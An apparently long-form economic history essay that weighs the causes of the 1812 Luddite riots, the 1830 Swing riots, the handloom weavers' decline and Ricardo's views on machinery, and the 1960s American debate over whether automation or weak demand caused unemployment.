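
Manufacturers blamed the Orders in Council. Yorkshire merchants and manufacturers heard at a meeting in April 1812 that more than £1 million of cloth was unsold in warehouses, and the figure went into a statement supporting their petitions. They were surely right that trade had collapsed. They also had an interest in blaming the Orders, because repeal would cost them nothing and leave their machines alone.

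Earl Fitzwilliam, the Crown's chief representative in the West Riding of Yorkshire, largely agreed about the cause. The Victorian Web quotes his view that outrage and conspiracy were "the offspring of distress and want of employment", and that only the "want of trade" made them formidable. But according to an old account of the riots, reprinted in History of Information's *The Ludd Machine-Breaking Riots Occur*, the lack of work was felt least in some of the places where disorder was most common. If that is correct, unemployment alone cannot explain who rioted. The slump could still have been a cause, since a man still in work could see his master buying a shearing frame because of it.

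Lord Byron came close to this point when he opposed the frame-breaking bill in his first speech to the House of Lords. He argued that in good times the larger frames might have benefited the masters without harming the men, but that they made the distress worse when goods were rotting in warehouses with no prospect of export. Byron was speaking about Nottingham, but the Yorkshire evidence fits his argument well.

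Machinery had defenders too. A handbill signed "An Old Weaver", held by The National Archives, compared the rioters to ferrymen protesting against a bridge. The writer argued that machines made goods cheaper and so opened a new way to send them around the world. This was reasonable as an account of the long run, but it was little help to a weaver in 1812, when war and blockade had closed many export markets.

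Ministers and many magistrates suspected a conspiracy against the state. In March 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, although Nottingham's town clerk had already reported that his informants would not help to convict a man who would hang for it. In the summer both Houses appointed secret committees. The Commons committee's report, printed in Hansard's *Commons Chamber* for 8 July 1812, described the rioters' roll-calls by number, signal rockets, committees that communicated through delegates, and an oath that threatened traitors with death. The committee thought the rioters had begun by attacking machinery and soon turned to seizing arms, but it could not say what their "ultimate object" was, or whether they had any purpose beyond trade. One member complained that the committee had relied entirely on government papers and had twice voted against examining witnesses.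 Another passage from the committees' work, quoted by The Victorian Web, warned of "revolutionary measures", based on information that its writers declined to describe.

Fitzwilliam, who was in the area, looked into the same rumours. He wrote to the new Home Secretary, Lord Sidmouth, on 25 July that when he asked for evidence of military drilling, the stories came to nothing and were "the offspring of fear" (*Report of Luddite activity in Yorkshire, 1812*). He had no doubt, however, that men had combined to destroy machinery and terrorise its owners. Fear spread faster than the attacks. Matthew Tomlinson, a farmer near Wakefield, wrote in his diary in April that everyone was talking about threshing machines and that many neighbours had dismantled theirs, although he believed no farm worker in the district was out of a job. He thought the panic itself would encourage attacks. Two weeks later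 somebody burned a barn containing a threshing machine about six miles from his farm.

General Maitland, whom the government sent north to restore order, reported on 9 May that perhaps the wisest answer was that "all the apparent causes contribute in some degree". *The search for 'General Ludd'* (Navickas, 2005) treats this as close to the conclusion a historian should reach. Maitland's answer is hard to fault, but he did not say how much each cause contributed, so it could not help a minister choose between lifting the Orders, importing grain and regulating frames.

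### The repeal of the Orders in Council

On 23 June 1812, six weeks after an assassin killed Perceval, the government revoked the Orders. This provided a rough test of the manufacturers' explanation. If they were right, trade should have revived and the attacks should have stopped.

The test fails because the attacks on machines had largely stopped by the end of April. The events of 1812 and early 1813 happened in this order.

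| Date | What changed | What the rioters did |
|---|---|---|
| March 1812 | Frame-breaking becomes a capital crime; more troops reach the Midlands | Frame-breaking there dies down |
| April and May 1812 | Owners fortify mills; troops pour into the north; magistrates make mass arrests; wheat reaches 126 shillings | Machine-breaking largely ends; raids for arms multiply; food riots continue |
| June 1812 | Britain revokes the Orders; the United States declares war | Raids for arms continue |
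| Late August 1812 | Courts try rioters | Food riots subside |
| January 1813 | Executioners at York hang 17 men | The movement ends as a serious threat |

Repression is the obvious explanation for the timing in the north. Randall cites an estimate that perhaps 35,000 soldiers, including militia, were available against the rioters. The croppers had already destroyed the easy targets, and the remaining mills were too strong to attack. By 2 November 1812 York Castle was "full of Luddites", according to a letter by Fitzwilliam reproduced in Luddite Bicentenary's *2nd November 1812* (2012).

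The repeal did not bring back normal trade either. The United States had declared war on Britain on 18 June, before news of the repeal could cross the Atlantic, so the most important market for Yorkshire and Lancashire stayed largely shut until the end of 1814. British exports as a whole recovered from their low point of 1811, but a fire at the London Custom House in 1814 destroyed the trade records for 1813, the first full year after the repeal. The effect of bread prices is no easier to isolate. Wheat stayed very expensive through the summer of 1812 and became much cheaper only after the good harvest of 1813, by which time the courts had broken the movement. The timing is therefore consistent with crediting the repeal, the harvest, the troops or the hangings with restoring order.

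Later events are more informative. In 1816 the Orders had been gone for four years and the war was over, but a bad harvest and a downturn in trade brought machine-breaking back. On 28 June 1816 Luddites smashed 53 frames at Heathcote and Boden's mill in Loughborough. Griffin points out that the main waves of machine-breaking in England, in 1811, 1816, 1826 and 1830, all coincided with crises or depressions. This is strong evidence that hard times set off the riots, which supports Fitzwilliam's view. It is weaker evidence that the machines were not a cause, because a slump can explain when people rioted but not why they attacked shearing frames rather than hand shears.

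### What historians agree on

Historians have argued for a century over what the Luddites wanted. J. L. and Barbara Hammond saw the disturbances largely as an industrial dispute to which the authorities overreacted, and they traced how a magistrate's spy had meddled in the Westhoughton affair. Frank Darvall described machine-breaking as a way to force concessions on wages and other matters. Eric Hobsbawm developed this idea in his 1952 essay "The Machine Breakers", calling machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". He based his argument partly on cases in which workers did not object to the machines they broke. In 1789, for example, striking miners at Long Benton, near Newcastle, wrecked the gear that made deep mining possible in order to put pressure on the owners.

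E. P. Thompson changed the argument in 1963 by describing Luddism as a response to the removal of the old laws that had protected workers, and as a movement always close to revolution. Malcolm Thomis replied in 1970 that the Luddites were people who broke machines as "a deliberate, calculated policy" and had little connection to radical politics. In 1979 John Dinwiddy studied the districts separately. He found that trade disputes and radical politics became entangled in the later stages of Luddism in Lancashire, Cheshire and Yorkshire, but found no sign of this in the Midlands.

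Most later work builds on Dinwiddy's approach. Randall describes a mixture of industrial, radical and revolutionary protest that varied by place and month. Navickas argues that a shared myth of General Ludd held the movement together better than any organisation did, and that rioters, spies and magistrates all believed in a network much larger than the real one. In a recent study that Griffin discusses, Matthew Roberts shows that the Midlands attacks were more rural than urban and treats them as one of the last episodes of an older kind of protest.

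Specialists now agree that the disturbances grew out of both hardship and hostility to new or altered machines that threatened customary practices and jobs. They also agree that the modern sense of "Luddite", a person who hates technology, misdescribes the people involved. That correction applies best to the Midlands, since the Yorkshire croppers did want to get rid of a machine and correctly judged that it would destroy their trade.

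Historians still disagree about whether the Luddites had political aims, and the evidence may never settle the question. The movement was secret, so historians depend heavily on magistrates' letters and on informers who had reasons to exaggerate. A spy working for Colonel Fletcher, a Bolton magistrate, reported that Napoleon was ready to send men and arms. Samuel Whitbread, an MP, told the Commons that ten of the men with blackened faces at a meeting on Dean Moor, near Manchester, were spies who had incited the others. Ministers were right that the movement had grown beyond a trade dispute, since the raids for arms were real, but nobody has shown that it planned a revolution.

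### Threshing machines in 1830

Economists have separated the effect of machines from other causes in a later wave of machine-breaking. In August 1830 farm workers in Kent began to destroy threshing machines, which separated grain from the husk and replaced the hand threshing that had been labourers' main winter work. The riots that followed, named after a mythical Captain Swing, included more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties. Other possible causes were bad weather, a poor harvest, and news of revolutions in France and Belgium.

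Threshing machines were scattered across the whole country, so Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, could compare thousands of places in the same bad year, an advantage that historians of Luddism lack. They searched 118,758 newspaper issues from 1800 to 1830 for advertisements mentioning threshing machines, added locations from official farming surveys, and matched the results to the riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6 per cent of the parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1 per cent of those with at least one.

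This comparison could still mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, or something else may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type as an instrument, meaning a factor that influences riots only by affecting whether farmers adopt machines. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay because it was hard to work. Clay should therefore have reduced the use of machines without affecting riots in any other way.

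A parish entirely on heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than a similar parish with no heavy soil. If soil affected riots only through machines, the difference in machines explains the whole difference in riots, so each machine caused 0.218 ÷ 0.034 = 6.4 riots. Controlling for region as well raises the estimate to 6.6. The average parish had 0.31 riots.

The method depends on the assumption about soil. Caprettini and Voth found that before 1830, parishes on heavy soil had about as much unrest as others and spent similar amounts on the poor, which supports the assumption. But wheat parishes may have suffered differently in 1830 for reasons unrelated to machines, and no test can fully rule that out.

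The figure of 6.4 also overstates the effect of a single machine, because the advertisements are an incomplete record. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those, or 11 per cent, had appeared in the advertisements. If the advertisements recorded the same share of machines everywhere, there were about nine machines for each one recorded, and the effect of a single machine falls to about 0.7 riots. That is still more than twice the number in an average parish.

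In the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work, the link between machines and riots was about a third as strong as in the more distant half. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which labourers used to keep animals. Caprettini and Voth treat both findings as suggestive, because the soil method does not work well on the smaller samples.

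These figures measure riots, not lost jobs or lower pay, and they don't establish how many of the 3,000 incidents the machines caused. In the study's data, about nine in ten of the parishes that rioted had no recorded machine, but the records are too incomplete to show how many of them really had none.

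## Weavers, Ricardo and Parliament: official inquiries into machinery, 1811-1841

The handloom weavers of Lancashire and western Scotland took their complaints about pay to Parliament, and four official inquiries looked into their distress between 1811 and 1841. Unlike a magistrate writing from Nottingham in 1812, committees could call witnesses and collect figures, so their reports are a good test of how much a careful inquiry can find out while a trade is still declining.

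### A trade that cheap yarn built

Cotton workers spin raw cotton into yarn and then weave the yarn into cloth. Machines took over spinning first. According to Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early eighteenth century and about 300 hours by 1795. Weaving still needed a person at a handloom, usually at home, so plentiful, cheap yarn made weavers scarce. In the best years, roughly 1780 to 1800, a weaver may have earned 40 shillings for a four-day week.

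Robert Allen argued in a 2018 article that these high earnings helped to destroy the trade. Higher wages meant that employers could save more by replacing weavers, so it paid to develop power looms that would have lost money at lower wages. Economists of the time already understood this. The Scottish economist J. R. McCulloch wrote in 1820 that when wages rise an employer has "an instant inducement to employ Machinery" (quoted in Ishii 2018, *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery*). High wages better explain why people developed the power loom than why mills later bought so many, because most of the looms came after weavers' earnings had collapsed.

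The figures below come from Acemoglu and Johnson, who took most of them from George Wood's 1910 work. They are rough, and a dash means there is no figure.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Weavers in factories | Power looms | Handloom weaver's weekly earnings (shillings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | few | – | 20 |
| 1813 | 212,000 | 3,000 | 2,400 | – |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 11,000 | 14,150 | 8.25 |
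| 1831 | 240,000 | 56,000 | – | 6.25 (in 1830) |
| 1833 | 213,000 | 75,000 | 100,000 | – |
| 1839 | 135,000 | – | – | – |
| 1850 | 40,000 | – | – | – |
| 1862 | 3,000 | – | – | – |

Handloom weavers' earnings fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820, while their number rose by 56,000. The power loom, which Acemoglu and Johnson blame, can't explain the early part of the fall. Average pay across the cotton industry dropped by a quarter between 1806 and 1815 while factory pay hardly moved, which implies that handloom weavers had already lost about 30 per cent. In 1813 Britain had 2,400 power looms. Even if each did the work of seven and a half handlooms, the highest ratio reported for the much better machines of the mid-1820s, together they would have matched 18,000 handlooms, in a trade with 212,000 weavers.

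A surplus of weavers is a more likely cause of their poverty than the power loom, which became a serious competitor in the 1820s, when weavers were already poor. The work was easy to learn and needed little money to start, so people kept joining. Ricardo wrote in 1821 that the end of a war also creates surplus labour, because soldiers and sailors enter the labour market, and that this lowers wages.

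### The committee of 1811

The first inquiry followed petitions from Manchester, Bolton and the Paisley district. The committee's report of June 1811, printed in Hansard's *On Petition of Several Weavers, &c*, attributed the weavers' distress to falling sales of cotton goods and did not blame machinery. This was probably right, because so few power looms were in use.

The committee was less accurate in calling the distress temporary. Trade seems to have recovered for a while, since a family of six near Colne in Lancashire could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814. By 1817 the same family could earn 24 shillings.

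Its members rejected every remedy put to them. They wrote that the case for limiting labour-saving methods would have applied equally to the first loom. They also argued that regulation would infringe workers' freedom to sell their labour as they chose, and that grants of money would raise expectations no government could meet. However, in 1808 a witness had told an earlier inquiry that the leading manufacturers of Bolton generally wanted a legal minimum wage, as the economic historian William Cunningham records in *The Industrial Revolution*.

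### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo, the most respected economist of the day, entered Parliament in 1819 and told the Commons that year that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. He had reasoned that if a machine put some stocking-makers out of work, the capital that had paid them would still exist, and its owners would use it to employ people making something else. Workers would also gain from cheaper goods. In 1821 he added a chapter to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in which he withdrew this opinion as far as workers were concerned, using an example to make his case.

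A capitalist has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 in food and other necessities to pay his workers. In a year they produce necessities worth £15,000. He consumes £2,000, his profit of 10 per cent, and begins the next year with £13,000 to pay workers, as before.

One year the capitalist has half his workers build a machine worth £7,500 while the other half make necessities worth £7,500. He consumes his usual £2,000, which leaves £5,500 for the next year's wages. He is no poorer, because his capital is still £20,000 (7,000 + 7,500 + 5,500), but at the old wage he can now employ only 42 of every 100 workers. From then on the remaining workers and the machine need to produce only £7,500 a year to replace the £5,500 and give him his £2,000. Total output has halved, but he has no reason to care because his income is the same.

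The workers in this example lose their jobs because their employer took the cost of the machine out of the fund for wages. The machine's productivity matters only if it is high enough to refill the fund. Nassau Senior stressed in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830) that an owner who built the machine out of his profits would leave the wage fund intact. Ricardo granted that inventions arrive gradually and that new savings usually pay for them, and he expected those savings to restore the demand for labour in time. He still concluded that workers' belief that machinery often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error". He opposed any attempt to discourage machines, because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody in Britain.

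Nobody knows exactly why Ricardo changed his mind. His new argument resembles one that John Barton published in 1817, but Ricardo rejected Barton's version that year. Acemoglu and Johnson think events persuaded him. He sat on the Commons committee on the Poor Laws from 1819, and the weavers' protests fed the movement for political reform. In August 1819 the authorities broke up the movement's large meeting in Manchester by force. The timing fits this explanation poorly, because Ishii describes a letter of 29 March 1820, seven months after the Manchester meeting, in which Ricardo still defended his old view.

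Ricardo wrote that letter to McCulloch, who had argued that the first effect of new machinery was to lower wages. McCulloch then wrote an article defending machinery, and soon afterwards found that Ricardo had become more critical of it. In June 1821 he complained to Ricardo that such a reversal by the leading economist damaged the whole subject. He argued that nobody would install a machine unless it made goods cheaper, and that cheaper goods benefited every class. People would either buy more cotton or spend their savings on other things, which would create work elsewhere. Ricardo replied that low prices are little use to people who have lost the income to buy anything. McCulloch answered that output could not fall unless prices rose, and that competition would prevent prices from rising.

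McCulloch was right about cotton output. Britain's raw cotton imports rose from 26 million pounds a year in the early 1790s to 300 million in the early 1830s, so Ricardo's mechanism, in which total output shrinks, can't explain the weavers' distress. But McCulloch had acknowledged that displaced workers would need time to move to other trades. He did not say how long, and weavers were still waiting to move in 1840.

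Acemoglu and Johnson explain better how workers can lose while output grows. A machine can raise output per worker while reducing what one more worker would add, and so lower the wage. If two people can mind all the looms in a shed, output per worker is very high, but a third person adds almost nothing. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that new tasks and new demand for labour raise wages. For many years the power loom brought weavers neither, and weavers had little bargaining power. Spinning was already mechanised, and clothing took only about 8 per cent of a working family's budget, so even halving its price would have freed only about 4 per cent for other purchases. This weakens McCulloch's argument that buyers' savings would create enough new jobs, at least at home.

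### From emigration to a royal commission

The Select Committee on Emigration gave the clearest official diagnosis in 1827. In *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers*, it identified the change from handloom to power loom and explained why the effects had been slow to appear. For some time the cotton industry had grown fast enough to absorb the displaced weavers. When trade slackened, they faced falling demand and faster machines at the same time, and they could not easily move to other trades because those were full. The committee correctly doubted that a revival of trade would bring their work back.

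Mills had installed power looms fastest in 1824 and 1825, so the committee had identified the mechanism within about three years. As a remedy, it proposed raising £75,000 to settle some 1,200 families, between six and seven thousand people, in the North American colonies. A relief charity offered £25,000 if others found the rest. Even if every emigrant had been a weaver, the scheme would have removed fewer than three in every hundred weavers.

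In June 1834 the Commons debated whether to appoint a committee on the weavers. Supporters pointed out that work had become plentiful but pay had hardly risen, which the usual theory of wages could not explain. According to Hansard, they thought the reason was that weavers lived in scattered villages, rarely met their employers and could not combine. Later evidence from Braintree in Essex, which *The Industrial Revolution* quotes, suggests another reason. Manufacturers there gave twelve weavers work that seven could have done, so that they would have spare hands when orders rose.

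The committee that followed listed five causes: machinery, war taxation, changes to the currency, exports of British yarn to foreign weavers, and competition among manufacturers working on low profits. It recommended a minimum wage. John Maxwell, the MP who brought in the bill in 1835, told the House that a weaver's weekly wage bought 281 pounds of flour in 1797 and 81 pounds in 1834. The first figure is wrong, though the error doesn't undermine his case. In the committee's report, 281 pounds is the average of the weights of flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat that the wage could have bought, and the figure for flour alone is 100 pounds.

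Charles Poulett Thomson, speaking for the government, asked how a minimum wage could cure any of the five causes. In his speech, recorded in Hansard's *Hand Loom Weavers*, he called the plan a delusion that would hurt the weavers most. His objection was strong on machinery, because a minimum wage would have made hand-woven cloth more expensive and sent more buyers to the mills. It was weaker on competition among manufacturers, where a common minimum might have stopped some from undercutting the rest. Manufacturers in Paisley had signed a voluntary agreement of this kind in 1829 and raised the rates the next year. The government opposed the bill outright, and it went no further.

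By December 1837 the two sides disagreed even about the facts. John Fielden, an MP who supported the weavers, described visits to 876 Manchester families who had 10½ pence a week per person left for food and clothing after rent, fuel and soap. A Manchester member answered with official returns showing that unemployment in one district had fallen sharply since August. He accepted that distress had grown worse that year but blamed the American market. Poulett Thomson now denied that machinery was a cause and said that there were too many weavers. Hansard records that the House rejected Fielden's motion for relief by 73 votes to 11.

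A royal commission, with Senior as its leading member, was already at work and continued until 1841. Its investigators disagreed about causes. One traced the decline of the West of England cloth trade to the Corn Laws and the return to gold-backed money. *The Industrial Revolution* quotes another, Hickson, who reported in 1840 that there were almost as many cotton handlooms as ever, but on Wood's figures the number of weavers had fallen by more than 40 per cent since 1831. Weavers asked the commission for stricter apprenticeship, an official price list or a tax on power looms. One commissioner wrote that their best friends were those who would help them into other work. Many had tried to find it. Charles Hindley, an MP, had complained in 1837 that factories turned weavers away while government agents arranged contracts for farm labourers to work in them.

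### Was refusal the right answer to a dying trade?

Cunningham defended the refusals by arguing that handloom weaving "was already doomed". In *The Industrial Revolution* he wrote that the only useful help was to get weavers out of the trade, and he thought this was a job for charity more than for government. This is a reasonable argument against a minimum wage, and the trade did disappear.

This account does not explain Parliament's refusals well, because the reasons for them changed. The committee of 1811 turned down aid because it thought the distress would pass. The committee of 1827, which most clearly forecast the end of the trade, asked for money. Poulett Thomson, who led the opposition to the weavers' proposals, did not think machinery was responsible. *The Industrial Revolution* itself notes that as late as 1840 people doubted whether machines could ever weave some fabrics.

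If a trade is doomed, that is also a reason to help people leave it. In 1835 the MP William Gillon pointed out that Parliament had voted £20 million to West Indian slave owners when it abolished slavery, and he asked for the same sum for the weavers. Another MP put the number who lived by weaving at 800,000. The money would have come to £25 each, nearly two years' earnings for a weaver on 5½ shillings a week. Several members also wanted to repeal the Corn Laws, which would have made food cheaper for weavers whatever the cause of their distress. The MP Joseph Hume blamed the laws' survival on the power of landowners in the House.

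E. P. Thompson claimed that the weavers' trade died out because weavers died, some of them early from poverty, and nobody replaced them, but the Open University's *'Alas Poor Weavers'* notes that other historians have challenged this. Many weavers seem to have found other work, since Wood's figures show their number falling by five-sixths between 1831 and 1850, too fast for deaths alone to explain. Cotton factories took on 144,000 more people over the same years, though many were women and children.

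Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class*, also objected to judging such people by whether later events proved them right. His point applies to the minimum wage bill, because a weaver of forty in 1835 could have accepted that handlooms would be gone in a generation and still have had good reason to ask how he would live until then.

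## Automation or weak demand? American unemployment, 1957-1966

In 1964 the United States came close to testing a suspected cause of unemployment by changing it and watching the effect. The committees that investigated the handloom weavers' distress could question witnesses but could not run such a test. American unemployment had been high for seven years, and economists disagreed about whether to blame machines or weak demand. Both camps had said what they expected to happen if the government raised demand. Congress then cut taxes, and within two years the answer was clear from the monthly unemployment figures.

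In 1953, the last year of the Korean War, 2.9 per cent of the labour force was out of work. The rate then rose and fell with the business cycle, but each recovery left it higher than the previous recovery had.

| | 1957 | 1958 | 1959 | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 | 1964 | 1965 | 1966 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment (%) | 4.3 | 6.8 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 3.8 |

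Machines were an obvious possible cause of unemployment. Between 1947 and 1964 the number of people working on farms fell from 8.2 million to 4.8 million, and coal mining lost 46 per cent of its jobs in seven years. Newspaper writers worried about computers that could run assembly lines and do secretaries' work. McGee's *Confronting Automation* calls this an "automation panic". Individual firms could not settle whether machines were the cause because, as Armer (1965) pointed out in *Testimony Before the Commission on Manpower, Automation and Technology*, a manager can't run an experiment in which only automation changes.

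### What each side expected

Those who blamed technology made two claims. The bolder one appeared in "The Triple Revolution", a memorandum that a group of academics, writers and activists sent to President Lyndon Johnson in March 1964. They argued that computers combined with self-regulating machines could produce almost without limit while needing ever fewer workers, so the government should guarantee everyone an income. If they were right, higher demand would raise output but create few jobs.

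In *Automation and the State*, published in Commentary, Ben Seligman put figures on a similar fear. Output per worker had grown by 3.6 per cent a year since 1960, so a private workforce of 60 million needed 2.1 million new jobs a year to keep unemployment from rising. Young people starting work needed another 1.5 million. The total, 3.6 million jobs, was 6 per cent of the workforce, which implies that output had to grow by about 6 per cent a year.

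Charles Killingsworth, a labour economist at Michigan State University, made a narrower claim, which he restated in *Structural unemployment without quotation marks* (Killingsworth, 1979). He argued that technology and other changes had "twisted" the demand for labour, lowering it for people with little schooling and raising it for the well educated, and that workers were adapting too slowly. He accepted that weak overall demand was part of the problem, but he expected a large increase in demand to create more jobs for skilled workers than for unskilled ones. He thought employers would then run short of educated workers, and inflation would set in before unemployment fell to 4 per cent.

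Walter Heller, who chaired President Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers, made the opposing case to a Senate subcommittee in his *Statement Before the Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower*, dated 28 October 1963 (Heller 1963). The Council blamed "fiscal drag". As the economy recovered, people moved into higher tax brackets, so tax revenue grew faster than government spending and stopped the recovery before everyone had work. The Council proposed a tax cut, eventually worth $13 billion. It predicted that the cut would bring unemployment down to 4 per cent and most help the groups with the highest unemployment, because employers would train people once they needed them. Robert Solow, who later made the remark about computers and productivity, was on the same side.

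A 1961 congressional staff study, mainly by Edward Kalachek, used figures for 1948 to 1957 to predict unemployment in each occupation and industry in 1960. Most of the groups thought vulnerable to technology had less unemployment than predicted, and economists cited the result for years as a refutation of Killingsworth's view. But the study failed as a test of that view because it examined a different claim, that structural change had suddenly raised unemployment after mid-1957 although demand was adequate. Killingsworth protested that nobody on his side had ever said this.

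### After the tax cut

Congress passed the tax cut early in 1964, when unemployment was 5.4 per cent. The rate was still about 5 per cent at the end of that year. It then fell faster than the Council had predicted, to 4.1 per cent at the end of 1965. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Monthly Labor Review* (1967) gives the rates by schooling for workers aged 18 and over.

| Schooling | March 1962 (%) | March 1964 (%) | March 1965 (%) | March 1966 (%) | Fall, 1964-66 (points) |
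|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight years or less | 8.0 | 7.6 | 5.9 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Some high school | 8.3 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| High school graduate | 5.1 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| A year or more of college | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| All | 6.0 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 3.7 | 1.8 |

The least educated gained most in percentage points, as the Council had said they would. All four groups gained about equally in proportion to where they started, by between 27 and 35 per cent. Neither comparison fits Killingsworth's prediction that the new jobs would go mainly to the educated.

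His prediction about inflation was more accurate. By December 1966 many new wage contracts exceeded the government's guideline of 3.2 per cent a year. But this pressure built up only when unemployment had fallen to about 4 per cent, so the economy had more room to expand than he had thought.

### The commission of 1966

In August 1964 Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress to study the question. By the time the commission reported in February 1966, unemployment had dropped to 3.8 per cent, according to Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014). The commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), attributed the high general level of unemployment since the Korean War to weak demand. It accepted that technology had put particular people out of particular jobs, but said that technology "eliminates jobs, not work".

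To keep unemployment from rising, output has to grow as fast as output per hour and the labour force combined, less any fall in working hours. Between 1953 and 1960 the labour force grew by 1.5 per cent a year but output by only 2.4 per cent. The Commission calculated that another 0.4 points of growth a year would have kept unemployment steady. This implies that output per hour was growing by no more than about 2 per cent a year, against 2.8 per cent over the whole postwar period. That makes automation an even less likely cause of the unemployment, and it conflicts with the Commission's own statement that productivity was growing unusually fast in the late 1950s. After 1960 output grew by slightly more than 4.5 per cent a year and unemployment fell, although Seligman's calculation implied that it would keep rising.

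The Commission also looked for signs that technical change had sped up. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by 2 per cent a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by 3.2 per cent a year since 1947. Without farming, the growth rate had risen only from 2 to 2.5 per cent. The Commission concluded that the pace had quickened, but without a sharp break.

Solow was one of the fourteen members, so they were not all neutral. But three union leaders also signed the report, including Walter Reuther of the car workers, who had strong reason to blame machines if the evidence allowed it. They called the analysis generally sound but complained that the report lacked urgency.

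The Commission chose evidence on schooling that favoured its case. It reported that unemployment had fallen most among the least educated in the year after the tax cut, and gave figures for people with eight years of schooling or less, high school graduates and college graduates. It left out people who had started high school but not finished, whose unemployment rate had risen from 7.3 to 7.4 per cent. Their rate fell sharply over the following year, so the general claim held, but the Commission did not have that figure in February 1966.

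### The war and the draft

The United States expanded its war in Vietnam from 1965, and Killingsworth argued that economists had credited the tax cut with the war's effects. Unemployment reached its lowest rate, 3.3 per cent, in early 1969, 2.1 points below the rate when the tax cut passed. He estimated that 0.9 points of this fall came from the draft, which took young men out of the civilian labour force and encouraged others to stay in college. Another 0.5 points came from government work and training programmes, which had grown and whose members statisticians had begun to count as employed in 1965. A further change of definitions in 1967 accounted for 0.2 points. He concluded that without these factors, which together made up 1.6 points, or about three-quarters of the fall, unemployment would not have dropped below about 4.9 per cent.

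This is a good reason not to use the 1969 figure as proof, but it is less convincing for 1965. Unemployment had fallen to 4.1 per cent by the end of that year, so for Killingsworth's floor of 4.9 per cent to hold, the factors he cites must already have lowered the rate by 0.8 points. That is half their eventual effect, before the 1967 change in definitions and with most of the war still to come. In early 1966 the Commission still expected the war to lower unemployment further.

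Killingsworth calculated that about half of the new blue-collar jobs between 1965 and 1968 were in defence industries. If military orders for the war created those jobs, the tax cut deserves less credit for the fall in unemployment. The jobs would still support the Council's view that weak demand had caused the unemployment, because military orders are a form of demand. The military draft lowered unemployment by removing workers from the civilian labour force, so its effect supports neither of the Council's claims.

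Economists have criticised the tax cut more than the diagnosis behind it. *The Kennedy-Johnson Tax Cut*, a revisionist history by Martin Prachowny, found no thoroughly detached evaluation of the policy. It quotes a 1972 judgement that fiscal policy after mid-1965 "failed miserably to live up to its advance billing", a complaint mainly about the inflation that followed.

### People the total left out

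The unemployment rate can fall because people leave the labour force, since it counts only those who have a job or are looking for one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports both the number unemployed and the rate, from which the size of the labour force can be calculated. Among people with eight years of schooling or less, the labour force shrank from about 17.2 million in March 1964 to about 15.9 million in March 1966. The number in work fell from roughly 15.9 million to 15.1 million, even though the economy was booming. Many of those who left were old enough to retire, and better-educated young people were taking their place. But some of the fall in the group's unemployment rate came from people leaving the labour force rather than finding work, and it isn't clear from the figures how many would have stayed if jobs had been easier to get. Killingsworth found that employment of less-educated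 men went on falling until 1969.

Unemployment remained much higher among Black workers than among white workers. Between March 1964 and March 1966 it fell from 10.0 to 7.0 per cent among non-white workers, about nine in ten of whom were Black, and from 5.0 to 3.3 per cent among white workers. In 1966 the rate was 7.0 per cent among non-white high school graduates but 4.7 per cent among white workers who had never gone beyond elementary school. A lack of schooling can't explain that difference, and more demand had not removed it. In a May 1965 lecture printed in *Negro Unemployment*, Killingsworth (1966) called Black unemployment the most serious part of the country's unemployment problem, and remarked that some of his listeners might be surprised to hear the country had such a problem.

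Low unemployment is also weak evidence about pay. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books complained in December 1966 that the Commission had avoided Ricardo's question of whether machines could permanently reduce the demand for labour. He imagined a commission of horses in 1907 that, after decades of rising employment and oat rations, recommended more spending to keep every horse at work. Cars and tractors then made most horses unnecessary, while output per remaining horse rose sharply. The reviewer thought the real issue for people was how income would be divided between workers and the owners of machines.

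The tax cut did not settle this objection. It showed that American employers in 1965 still wanted millions more workers when they had customers, which refuted the claim that machines had already made work scarce. But it could not show whether automation had held down wages or what later machines would do.

### Did evidence end the argument?

American economists had argued over "technological unemployment" once before, in the late 1920s and the 1930s. In his 1996 history of both disputes, Gregory Woirol traces the earlier one from arguments over theory to a series of statistical studies. Unemployment stayed high throughout the 1930s, so economists had no recovery against which to test the rival explanations. Regardless of what the studies had shown, the question lost its urgency when the Second World War brought the jobs back.

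It is harder to say whether the argument of the 1960s was resolved or just faded, because the return of jobs was the main evidence and would also have made the question less pressing. The prediction that higher demand would bring few jobs was wrong then and has stayed wrong. American unemployment was 4.0 per cent in 2000, after more than three further decades of computers. Most economists also accepted that weak demand had caused the high unemployment after 1957, and the evidence from 1964 and 1965 supports that view.

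Economists derided Killingsworth's claim about skills while unemployment was low and took it up again when unemployment rose in the 1970s. In October 1963, when the rate was 5.6 per cent, the Council's chairman told the Senate that structural problems would be no obstacle to full employment. In July 1978, when the rate was 5.7 per cent, a later chairman said that policy had to attack specific structural problems. Both may have been right about their own time. But Killingsworth thought that opinion had changed much more than the economy had, and he admitted that his side's arguments had done little to change it. He credited "the march of events", a phrase he took from the economist John Kenneth Galbraith.

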